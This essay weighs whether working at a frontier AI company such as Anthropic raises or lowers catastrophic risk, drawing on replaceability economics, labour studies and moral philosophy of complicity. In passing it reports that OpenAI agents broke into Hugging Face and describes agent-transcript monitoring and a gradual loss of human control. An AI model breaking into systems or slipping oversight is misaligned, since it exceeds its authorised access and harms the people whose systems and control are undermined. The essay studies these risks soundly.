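In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to believe it ought to drive progress towards self-improving AI. He cites the removal of the pledge to pause as one example of safety policy giving way to competition. He was disturbed by how strong a case people needed to make before the company would take any decision that risked falling behind.

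Zarkesh credits Anthropic for its alignment research, its openness and its work on regulation, but he finds its net effect hard to justify. He thinks the company sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. In terms of the formula, he thinks $a$ is large. He adds that Anthropic's hawkish view of its competitors and of China has hindered cooperation.

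Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's staff have a motive to keep distrusting its rivals, because the company's case for leading depends heavily on that distrust. If they saw OpenAI more charitably, their own work would be harder to defend. In the table above, raising the estimate of the rival's risk, $r$, from 20 to 25 per cent made a harmful company look helpful, and nobody can check such an estimate. He says he didn't appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

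People who leave have motives too. Zarkesh presumably wants to believe he was right to quit, and his former colleagues can reply that rivals sometimes deserve distrust. OpenAI's agents, after all, were the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A motive for believing something is a good reason to ask people with no stake in a high answer, though it isn't evidence that the belief is false. Applicants can ask such people more easily than employees can, for instance by asking Google DeepMind staff to compare Anthropic with OpenAI.

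### Pacing from September to December 2026

Anthropic has also done things that no one would have expected from Zarkesh's account of 2024 and 2025, as he acknowledges. The first came in September, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. Amodei proposed that every frontier company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that governments seek worldwide coordination. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

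Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. His promise is good evidence for the Race to the Top, because it came so soon after Amodei's and copied a specific practice. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out, he didn't name a policy.

Outside evaluators from METR arrived at Anthropic in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. A few days earlier,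 Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and Mowshowitz thinks they have given less access than they promised.

Even so, METR's staff can find out far more than outsiders could before. Their presence also weakens the research part of Anthropic's case a little. If independent specialists can study frontier models inside AI companies, some safety research may not require a safety-minded company to build its own.

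On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the perplexity of the company's models, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of the score as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Pachocki said that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

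Pachocki also proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and stay within them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives his example of a milestone, a successor to the current monitoring of a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports weaknesses he lists himself, including that companies test on different data and that the score misses the large gains models make by reasoning step by step.

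Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch", although he suspects that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reproduces a comment in which Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. If OpenAI is becoming more careful, perhaps partly because of Anthropic's example, the gap between $r$ and $c$ is closing. The careful-leader argument therefore weakens as the Race to the Top succeeds, because Anthropic has less reason to lead. With the rival's risk at 16 per cent instead of 20 and everything else as in the first example, the careful company would remove 0.4 points on average and add 3.

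Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, to safety and security projects. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

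He reckons the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. The 14 days are much less impressive. Häggström (2026) says in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer nearly leaves him speechless. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The proposed law would roughly deliver that, since six waits of 60 to 90 days come to 12 to 18 months, but the voluntary rule delivers a small fraction of it.

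According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic had put the general release of new frontier models on hold. OpenAI also released two new models, as Mowshowitz mentions in his Thanksgiving-week post. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on news of the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that markets would punish any voluntary restraint.

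Together, these steps are evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety. They lower $a$ and probably $c$. If they halved the three points of acceleration in the first example, the total would fall to 19.5 per cent and the bet would be worth making. The steps count as evidence even though they are small, but accepting six weeks does not prove that the company would accept six months.

### Whether a company could stop alone

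Geoffrey Irving, who puts the risk at about 50 per cent, thinks companies could stop on their own. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely. So he seems to agree with Irving that Anthropic could stop, but to disagree about whether it has reason to yet.

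That makes the safety belief very important, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei explains neither why he holds it nor why he would notice if it were false. The assurance is also weaker than the similar pledge in the old policy, which tied a pause to conditions that outsiders could read. The assurance depends instead on what the company's leaders come to believe, and Zarkesh's letter gives reasons to think they would find it hard to change their minds.

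Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disputes the rest of Amodei's case in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so pacing at home can't be enough. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would gain time and show China that the offer is serious. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

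A pause by Anthropic alone would achieve less than the one Lifland wants, and the race models differ on how much rivals would slow down in response. In the first row of the table, a company that dropped out would reduce the risk from 21 to 20 per cent. In each of the other four rows, it would raise the risk by one percentage point. Someone who thinks Anthropic should stop alone therefore has to believe either that it is only slightly more careful than its rivals or that they would stop too. Both are easier to believe after the events of the autumn than they were in February.

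### Rotblat and the German bomb

Anthropic's bet depends on the condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless", so it should end if that stops being true. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, took a similar condition seriously. He joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build a bomb and thought that only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using it.

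Rotblat described his departure in a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb programme. His reason for being there had gone, so he asked to leave, and he left in December, seven months before the first test.

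Many of Rotblat's colleagues had started with the same fear of Germany, but they stayed. By his account, some were curious to see whether their calculations were right, some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. The argument about Japan was serious, but it was different from the one that had brought them to Los Alamos. Someone who had joined to deter Hitler needed to ask whether they would also have joined to end the war with Japan.

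The analogy is imperfect because Germany had a single programme, and Allied intelligence could discover that it had ended. Anthropic has several rivals in at least two countries. It would still face xAI if OpenAI became as careful as anyone could wish, and China if every American company agreed to slow down. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. He may be right. Still, this justification could last for ever because it can pass from one rival to the next, and an employee who relies on it may never get news as clear as Rotblat got.

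Before signing, an applicant who accepts the careful-leader argument can write down which rival worries them, how much more dangerous they think it is than their employer, and what would change their mind. A binding limit on every American company might change one person's mind, while another might need to see a verified agreement with China.

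## How much difference one employee makes

In the first example of the careful company's bet, its presence raised the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 21 per cent. An applicant who finds that example realistic still doesn't know what their own joining would do. The simplest estimate divides the company's effect by its staff. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic: The ‘responsible’ AI company?*. If a company of that size adds one percentage point to the chance that everybody dies, the average employee's share is

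$$\frac{0.01}{5300} \approx 0.0000019$$

or about 2 in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that comes to some 15,000 expected deaths. If other people would have done nine-tenths of the employee's work anyway, the figure falls to about 1,500.

The percentage point is invented, and whether the company raises or lowers the risk matters as much as the amount. In the other four rows of that table, the company lowered the risk by one point, so the same division would give 15,000 expected lives saved per average employee. The calculation therefore can't settle whether to join. It does suggest that an employee's effect is trivial only if others would have done almost all of the same work. Even if they would have done 99 per cent of it, 150 expected deaths would remain.

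### Someone else will take the job

The usual reason for heavily discounting one employee's impact is that somebody else will do the work if the applicant refuses. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) gives the example of Sophie, a doctor who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, a slightly less effective doctor would take it and save perhaps nine. Her decision to take the job therefore saves only about one additional life a week.

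MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs that seem harmful. If Sophie refuses to work as an engineer for a petrochemical company, someone else will take the job, and the company will emit just as much carbon dioxide. It may emit more, because the other engineer probably cares less about the climate. Sophie plans to give away much of her salary, so MacAskill thinks her taking the job would make some people better off and no one worse off. His real-life example is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and spent the proceeds on saving 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than another manager would have. MacAskill doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man.

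He does see a complication for some careers, such as speculating in wheat. A trader may do no more harm than her replacement would, but her trades will harm different people, who can complain that they would have been fine without her. Extinction doesn't raise this problem, because it would kill everyone no matter who did the work. In that respect, a job at an AI company resembles Sophie's job in petrochemicals.

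A more important difference is that any harm from capabilities work comes from doing the job well. MacAskill's argument requires Sophie to do no more harm than her replacement, which is plausible for a petrochemical engineer, since a better engineer doesn't necessarily emit more carbon dioxide. But if more powerful models are the danger, a company that hires the candidate best at making them powerful also hires the one who will add most to the danger. Schindler avoided this problem by running his factories badly. A researcher who copied him would have to deceive the employer every day, and probably wouldn't keep the job for long.

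### Why replacement is incomplete

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, once used replaceability as a partial defence of harmful jobs, and sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact was typically close to zero. It withdrew this and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). Replaceability implies that a worker makes less difference than their output suggests, but not how much less, and "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. Employers often say that hiring is very hard, which suggests that the best candidate is much better than the next.

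The charity's guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) makes similar points about AI. Many people apply to these companies, but an offer is some evidence that its recipient would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of talent, so a larger supply will mean more work gets done.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance the post stays empty if the applicant refuses, and that otherwise the next candidate does 90 per cent as much work. Without the applicant, the company can expect $0.8 \times 0.9 = 72$ per cent of the work. The applicant adds the other 28 per cent, or about 4,200 expected deaths, compared with 1,500 under the nine-tenths discount used for Sophie's charity. That discount assumes that the employer always fills the post with somebody nearly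 as good.

If an applicant accepts Anthropic's offer, Anthropic's second choice may go to OpenAI instead and take a post that someone else would have had. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this the iteration effect, and argues that comparing oneself only with one's immediate replacement is too simple. If the chain of displacements ends with someone leaving for an unrelated industry, that departure partly offsets the applicant's arrival, but AI development gains a whole extra worker if the last person displaced fills a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

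The standard model of supply and demand gives a rough idea of how these chains end on average. One more willing worker pushes pay down slightly. Companies then hire a little more, and a few other people decide to work elsewhere. Total employment in the industry rises by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_d+\varepsilon_s}$$

of a worker, where $\varepsilon_d$ measures how strongly companies' hiring responds to pay and $\varepsilon_s$ how strongly workers' willingness to take the jobs responds. If the two are equal, the industry gains half a worker. Others replace nine-tenths of a worker only if $\varepsilon_s$ is nine times as large as $\varepsilon_d$. That may be realistic for accountants, who can come from any other industry. It is hard to believe of people who know how to train frontier models, because a pay rise can't produce many more of them within a year. An important exception is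 a company that has fixed its number of posts regardless of pay. Its $\varepsilon_d$ is zero, so one refusal doesn't change how many people work there, although it may change how good they are.

If an applicant discounts the harm they would do because someone else would otherwise take the job, the same discount applies to the good they would do. Someone who thinks a replacement would do nine-tenths of the harm can't count the full value of the safety research they hope to do at the company, unless they can explain why that part of the job is harder to fill.

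### Why the average can mislead

Dividing by 5,300 gives an average contribution, but a decision depends on the marginal contribution, which can be very different. If a missile launch requires two keys and two officers each turn one, each officer's marginal contribution is one launch, and the contributions add up to two launches. If either key is enough and both officers turn theirs, each officer's marginal contribution is zero, and so is the total.

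The last person to join a large research organisation can also add more or less risk than the average employee, though the case is less clear-cut than that of the missile silos. If the risk a company adds grew with the square root of its number of staff, because extra people duplicated one another's work, the last person to join would add only half the average, or about 7,500 expected deaths before any discount for replacement. If extra people made their colleagues more productive, the last one could add more than the average. Dividing by current staff also leaves out former employees, investors and chip makers, who all helped to produce the risk.

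Differences between jobs probably matter more. 80,000 Hours thinks most jobs at these companies speed up AI, either through research or by making the company more successful. It suspects building larger models with more data and computing power contributes most, followed by improving model designs, algorithms and data quality. It ranks fine-tuning and applications lower, though it notes that good products attract investment, which pays for the next model. This ranking dates from 2024. Developers have since made large gains by training models to reason step by step, so it now seems to rank work done after pretraining too low.

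The ranking can greatly change the calculation. If 500 of the 5,300 employees accounted for half of the added risk, each of them would have an average share of 80,000 expected deaths, while each of the other 4,800 would have about 8,300. Those 500 would usually be harder to replace as well. A pretraining specialist like Coxon might therefore have many times the effect of a recruiter at the same company with the same beliefs about it.

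Seniority has a more complicated effect. A junior engineer mostly carries out other people's plans, and many others could do the same work. A research director decides which projects get computing power, which affects the work of hundreds of people, but the company would appoint somebody else if they refused the post. The director's marginal contribution is therefore mostly the difference between their decisions and those another director would have made. That difference could be very large, and a cautious director could reduce the risk.

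Some people defend a few years of capabilities work on the ground that one more worker makes little difference. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours estimates that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person adds about a 6,000th to the field. The adviser thinks that what the person learns will help safety more than their work advances capabilities. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fraction being small. If the whole field added only one percentage point of extinction risk, a 6,000th of that would still be about 13,000 expected deaths. 80,000 Hours is wary of this kind of argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, though it doesn't think the argument is always wrong.

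### What happens when researchers disappear

Economists have studied scientists in other fields who left their posts for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going, though nobody has run an experiment in which AI companies lose researchers at random. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed 5,267 collaborators of 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They matched nearly all of these collaborators with similar scientists whose own eminent co-authors were still alive, and compared how the two groups' publication counts changed, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

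After a star died, the collaborators' output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years. It was steeper among collaborators who worked on topics close to the star's, but not significantly steeper among those who had written the most papers with the star or done so most recently. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had mainly lost a source of ideas, and that the loss of particular skills within a team can't explain the whole effect. Each star had about 47 collaborators, so their combined loss was roughly equal to the entire output of two to four of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

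So a star seems to matter more than their own publications suggest, at least to the people around them. But a whole field can recover from losing one. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the deaths of 452 stars and the 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked. Relative to similar subfields, the number of papers by a star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent after the death, while the number by outsiders rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a ninth of the papers, so the increase fully made up for the loss within five years. The outsiders' papers also drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star.

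An applicant who worries about a global catastrophe should care more about progress across the field than at any one laboratory. Losing even a very good scientist might hardly slow the field, and might send it in a new and fruitful direction.

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and some departments lost far more people than others. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) used these differences to study the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed, with data from 1925 to 1938. It found no evidence that losing local colleagues, even excellent ones, made the remaining scientists less productive. An earlier version of the paper reported that good co-authors mattered a great deal to professors, and that good local professors mattered to doctoral students.

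The dismissals did reduce the output of whole departments. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared them with the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varies), and the reduction lasted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. The two papers are compatible because the scientists who stayed could carry on as before while their departments lost the work of those who had gone and, presumably, failed to find equally good replacements.

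These results don't transfer easily to AI companies. University scientists mostly run their own small laboratories, while a frontier model needs a large coordinated team and enormous computing power. Azoulay and co-authors (2019) warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure, such as particle physics, where expensive equipment forces everybody into a few large teams. Frontier AI looks more like particle physics than most of biology does. Computing power surely matters more to frontier AI than buildings mattered to mathematicians in the 1930s, so Waldinger's comparison of people and buildings may not hold for AI either.

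The scientists in these studies were also established, and many were famous, whereas an applicant who declines an offer takes away no knowledge that the company already relies on. None of the studies measures danger. If a catastrophe is possible within a few years, a loss that a field makes up in five years could still matter a lot. On the other hand, many of the scientists Germany dismissed kept working abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did. Similarly, if someone refuses Anthropic and joins OpenAI, the AI industry loses less than Anthropic does.

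The evidence suggests that a company probably couldn't quickly replace nine-tenths of an exceptional researcher's contribution, but it gives an ordinary applicant much less reason to think they would be hard to replace.

### When AI does much of the research

All of these studies predate the possibility of filling the job with AI instead of another person. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index, published by Anthropic in September 2026, of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. On its scale, AI "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main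 internal platform at any time, nearly six for every employee.

The 26 per cent is a rough figure. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to assess its own work is risky. The figure also does not mean that Anthropic needs 26 per cent fewer people, since people still supervise the tasks that Claude leads.

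Automation could make a new employee matter less. One test gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results, a job that might otherwise go to a junior researcher. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. If a junior researcher declines an offer, a company with spare computing power may run more agents instead of hiring someone else.

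It could also make the remaining people matter more. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude was producing so much code that human review had become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process makes the slower parts a larger share of the total time. If AI does a fraction $f$ of the work $k$ times as fast, the time for the whole project falls from 1 to

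$$(1-f)+\frac{f}{k}$$

If automation makes 90 per cent of the work ten times faster ($f = 0.9$, $k = 10$), the project takes 0.19 of its original time. The tenth that people do still takes 0.1, so it now accounts for 53 per cent of the total instead of 10. Someone who makes the human part 1 per cent quicker therefore shortens the project by about 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent before automation.

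The average share would also rise if companies needed fewer people. If 100 employees and a large number of AI agents added one percentage point of extinction risk, the average employee's share would be 800,000 expected deaths. Each of the 100 would still be replaceable, but the company would have good reason to choose them very carefully.

Which effect is larger depends on the job and on how much AI has sped up research. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress greatly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) consider the extent and effects of automation uncertain and propose several measurements that would help, including capital's share of spending on AI research. If nearly all the money went on chips and electricity, that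 would suggest that an additional researcher contributes little. But it could also mean that a few people direct a vast amount of computing power, so losing one might matter a lot. The measurement would be more useful to an applicant who also knew which jobs were bottlenecks.

Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach human reviewers. The people who review those cases could have an unusually large effect on whether the company notices a problem. An engineer who makes every agent faster would speed up some safety research, but mostly other work. In one week of July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic cautions that these shares understate safety work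 that depends more on people's time.

### Contributions that usually change nothing

A company launches a model on the planned date or, if something goes wrong, perhaps three months later, so hiring one more engineer doesn't bring the launch forward by a few minutes. Most contributions to a large project might therefore make no difference at all, while a few make a big difference. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, mostly using examples about food.

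Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) describes a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each take one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a difference that any villager could notice. Glover thinks it would be absurd to let the bandits off. He holds that when harm is a matter of degree, someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. He doesn't say the same about all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where a single vote either changes the result or doesn't.

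Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) considers a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on the number of chickens that die, and one causes an order for 25. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one dead chicken, the same as the average effect per purchase.

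The same reasoning can apply to training a model. Suppose a company can start a large training run only at the beginning of a quarter, when its computers become free, and one engineer's work finishes the preparations a day early. Usually the run still starts on the same date. But about one time in 90, finishing a day early lets the company start 90 days sooner, so the expected gain is about one day.

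In *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism and the Problem with the Expected Consequences Response* (2019), Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat and wholesalers keep stock, so a small fall in demand may disappear before it reaches a farm. The chance that one customer makes a difference can then be much smaller than in Kagan's example, and the expected effect of one purchase can be far below the average effect. AI companies have slack too. If the engineers normally finish a month before the computers are free, an employee who saves them another day will almost never make a difference.

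Budolfson is right that nobody can assume one employee's effect equals the average, but the true figure can also be higher. If managers plan the preparations to finish just before the computers become free, one day of work might determine whether the preparations are ready in time for one run in ten. The expected gain would then be nine days instead of one. Slack may also shrink once managers notice it, since they can set a more ambitious schedule for engineers who always finish early.

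Julia Nefsky makes a more basic objection in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). Kagan thinks that if many acts together cause a harm, at least one of them must make a difference. Nefsky replies that this needn't be so where the boundary is vague. Removing grains one at a time eventually destroys a heap of sand, but there may be no single grain whose removal destroys it. If some harms are like that, nobody has even a small chance of performing the decisive act, and the calculation with the chickens doesn't work.

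Her objection seems weaker for extinction than for a gradual loss of human control. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and its probability can rise by 2 in a million without anyone noticing. But people might lose control through thousands of small decisions to let AI systems do a little more, without any single decision marking the point where control was lost. Someone who helps to build such systems may be unable to identify any difference they made. Many people would still hold them partly responsible, but for a reason that doesn't depend on how much difference they made.

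Where there is a definite threshold, an applicant can learn something about how close the company is to it. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. If they would give the work to agents, or to one of five similar candidates, your contribution is probably small. If an important training run would be delayed by three months, joining might bring the next model forward by that much. Recruiters often tell candidates that the company badly needs them, so an applicant should ask exactly what would be late.

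## Taking part in a wrong when it makes no difference

Suppose an applicant learns that turning down the job would delay nothing, because five equally good candidates are waiting. A consequentialist then has almost nothing left to weigh. Many other people would still feel they shouldn't help build something they think could kill everyone. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about whether that feeling reflects a real reason to refuse.

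### George and the keener rival

The best-known example is an imaginary case from Bernard Williams's half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples who will do it with more zeal. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

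If George accepts the job, his family will be better off and weapons development will be slower. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, should therefore find it obvious that he ought to take it, but Williams thinks they are wrong.

Williams starts his explanation from what he calls commitments, the projects and attitudes that a person takes most seriously, which may concern a cause, a career or another person. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to weapons as one source of satisfaction among many, and expects him to drop it whenever other people's plans mean that dropping it would produce more satisfaction overall. The keen rival's plans then determine what George does with his life. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity in the most literal sense, because George's actions would no longer come from his own convictions. He connects integrity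 with the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what others do.

Williams doesn't claim that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other case, a botanist named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, and says that integrity alone doesn't settle either dilemma. He leaves open why it seems to matter less in Jim's case who does the killing, and whether it matters that the captives are real people standing in front of Jim, rather than hypothetical, future or distant ones.

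Like George's job, a job at an AI company means years of work, and nobody in particular is about to die. But as in Jim's case, lives are at stake, and far more of them. Someone who could save most of them by joining would have a very strong reason to join.

Williams's appeal to integrity also applies to whatever commitments a person happens to have. Someone who has wanted to build a thinking machine since age twelve might show integrity by accepting the offer. So Williams can explain why a person who already cares deeply about the danger shouldn't treat that concern as just another preference, but he can't give someone without that concern a reason to decline. Such a reason would have to come from something wrong with the work itself.

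### Whether refusal is self-indulgent

Critics of George can say that he is keeping his hands clean while other people bear the consequences, since his refusal gives the weapons laboratory a more enthusiastic chemist. One version of this criticism accuses him of squeamishness. On this view, his disgust at weapons research is only an unpleasant feeling, which counts for little when many lives are at stake. Williams replies that George's disgust expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and that George doesn't experience it as something like nausea. Anyone who thinks this belief is mistaken has to argue against it instead of calling him squeamish.

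Another version is that George cares more about his own virtue than about anybody it might help. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams agrees that this would be a fault and tries to define it. In his account, self-indulgence is when concern that should be for another person has turned into concern for oneself. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the thought of expressing it. Similarly, a man might do something reckless out of love for Isolde, or out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan.

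Refusing to do something doesn't show that a person has this fault. Williams points out that "not through me" doesn't express a motive, because whoever says it must have some other motive for refusing, which might be pride or a fear of contamination, but might also be horror at what the weapons do to people. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about being benefactors than about the people they benefit. So the charge fits some people who accept AI jobs. A researcher has this fault if she joins Anthropic in order to be one of the people who saved the world, just as she would if she turned the job down for the sake of having refused.

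Williams treats sacrifice as evidence against self-indulgence, though not as proof, since people will also suffer for their self-image. So the unvested shares Coxon gave up count in his favour. An applicant who declines one well-paid job and takes another has less evidence of this kind, and might ask whether they would still refuse if they could never tell anyone.

This defends George's motives, but it doesn't show that he is right. Williams himself remarks that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, while the captives have no interest in Jim's. The people endangered by AI are like the captives. They want the danger to fall, and it doesn't comfort them that a particular engineer had nothing to do with it. If an engineer could be certain that refusing the job would increase the danger, the people endangered would have good reason to complain about the refusal.

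Williams builds that kind of certainty into his examples, and calls it a cop-out to escape every such dilemma by doubting that the terrible act would do any good. But he accepts that the more horrible an act is, the more certain its good result has to be. An applicant often has little evidence about the keener rival beyond what a recruiter says.

### Wrongs that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit argued that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither person would have acted wrongly, which is absurd.

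This requires a way to tell who belongs to the group. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had no part in killing him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

Suppose a company employs 300 researchers who know how to train its models, and needs at least 200 of them. Any 101 could stop the work by leaving, so there is more than one smallest group that could stop it. Parfit recognised this kind of problem, in an example where five people stand on a rescue platform that needs only four. But every researcher belongs to at least one of these groups, which seems enough to count them all as taking part. If a similar rival would otherwise build an equally dangerous model, a smallest group contains 101 researchers from each company, and "someone else would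 have done it" is no better an excuse for them than for the gunmen. The company's cooks belong to none of these groups, because the researchers could continue the work without them.

By 1988 Parfit had changed his mind. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*, he argues that his appeal to groups was a mistake, because blame depends on what each person had reason to believe. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing a man. If they agreed in advance to shoot, each made it more likely that the other would. In the unusual remaining case, each is certain that the other will shoot and has done nothing to bring this about. Parfit says that they may then deserve blame, depending on why they shot.

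The draft is a useful corrective for anyone who thinks their work makes no difference. An employee who is 95 per cent sure of this must still allow a 5 per cent chance that their work does make a difference. Being part of a large workforce doesn't reduce each employee's blame either. Parfit denies that blame is a fixed quantity to be shared out, since two murderers don't each deserve half as much as one. But he has little to say against a well-meaning employee who really is certain to make no difference.

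In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a wrong they intentionally took part in, even if they made no significant difference to it. One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945. More than a thousand Allied bombers took part, and no single crew made a significant difference to the destruction. Kutz holds each airman accountable because each intentionally participated. Participating means acting with the intention of doing one's part in what a group is doing. It doesn't require wanting the result, so a navigator who hated the raid still took part in it.

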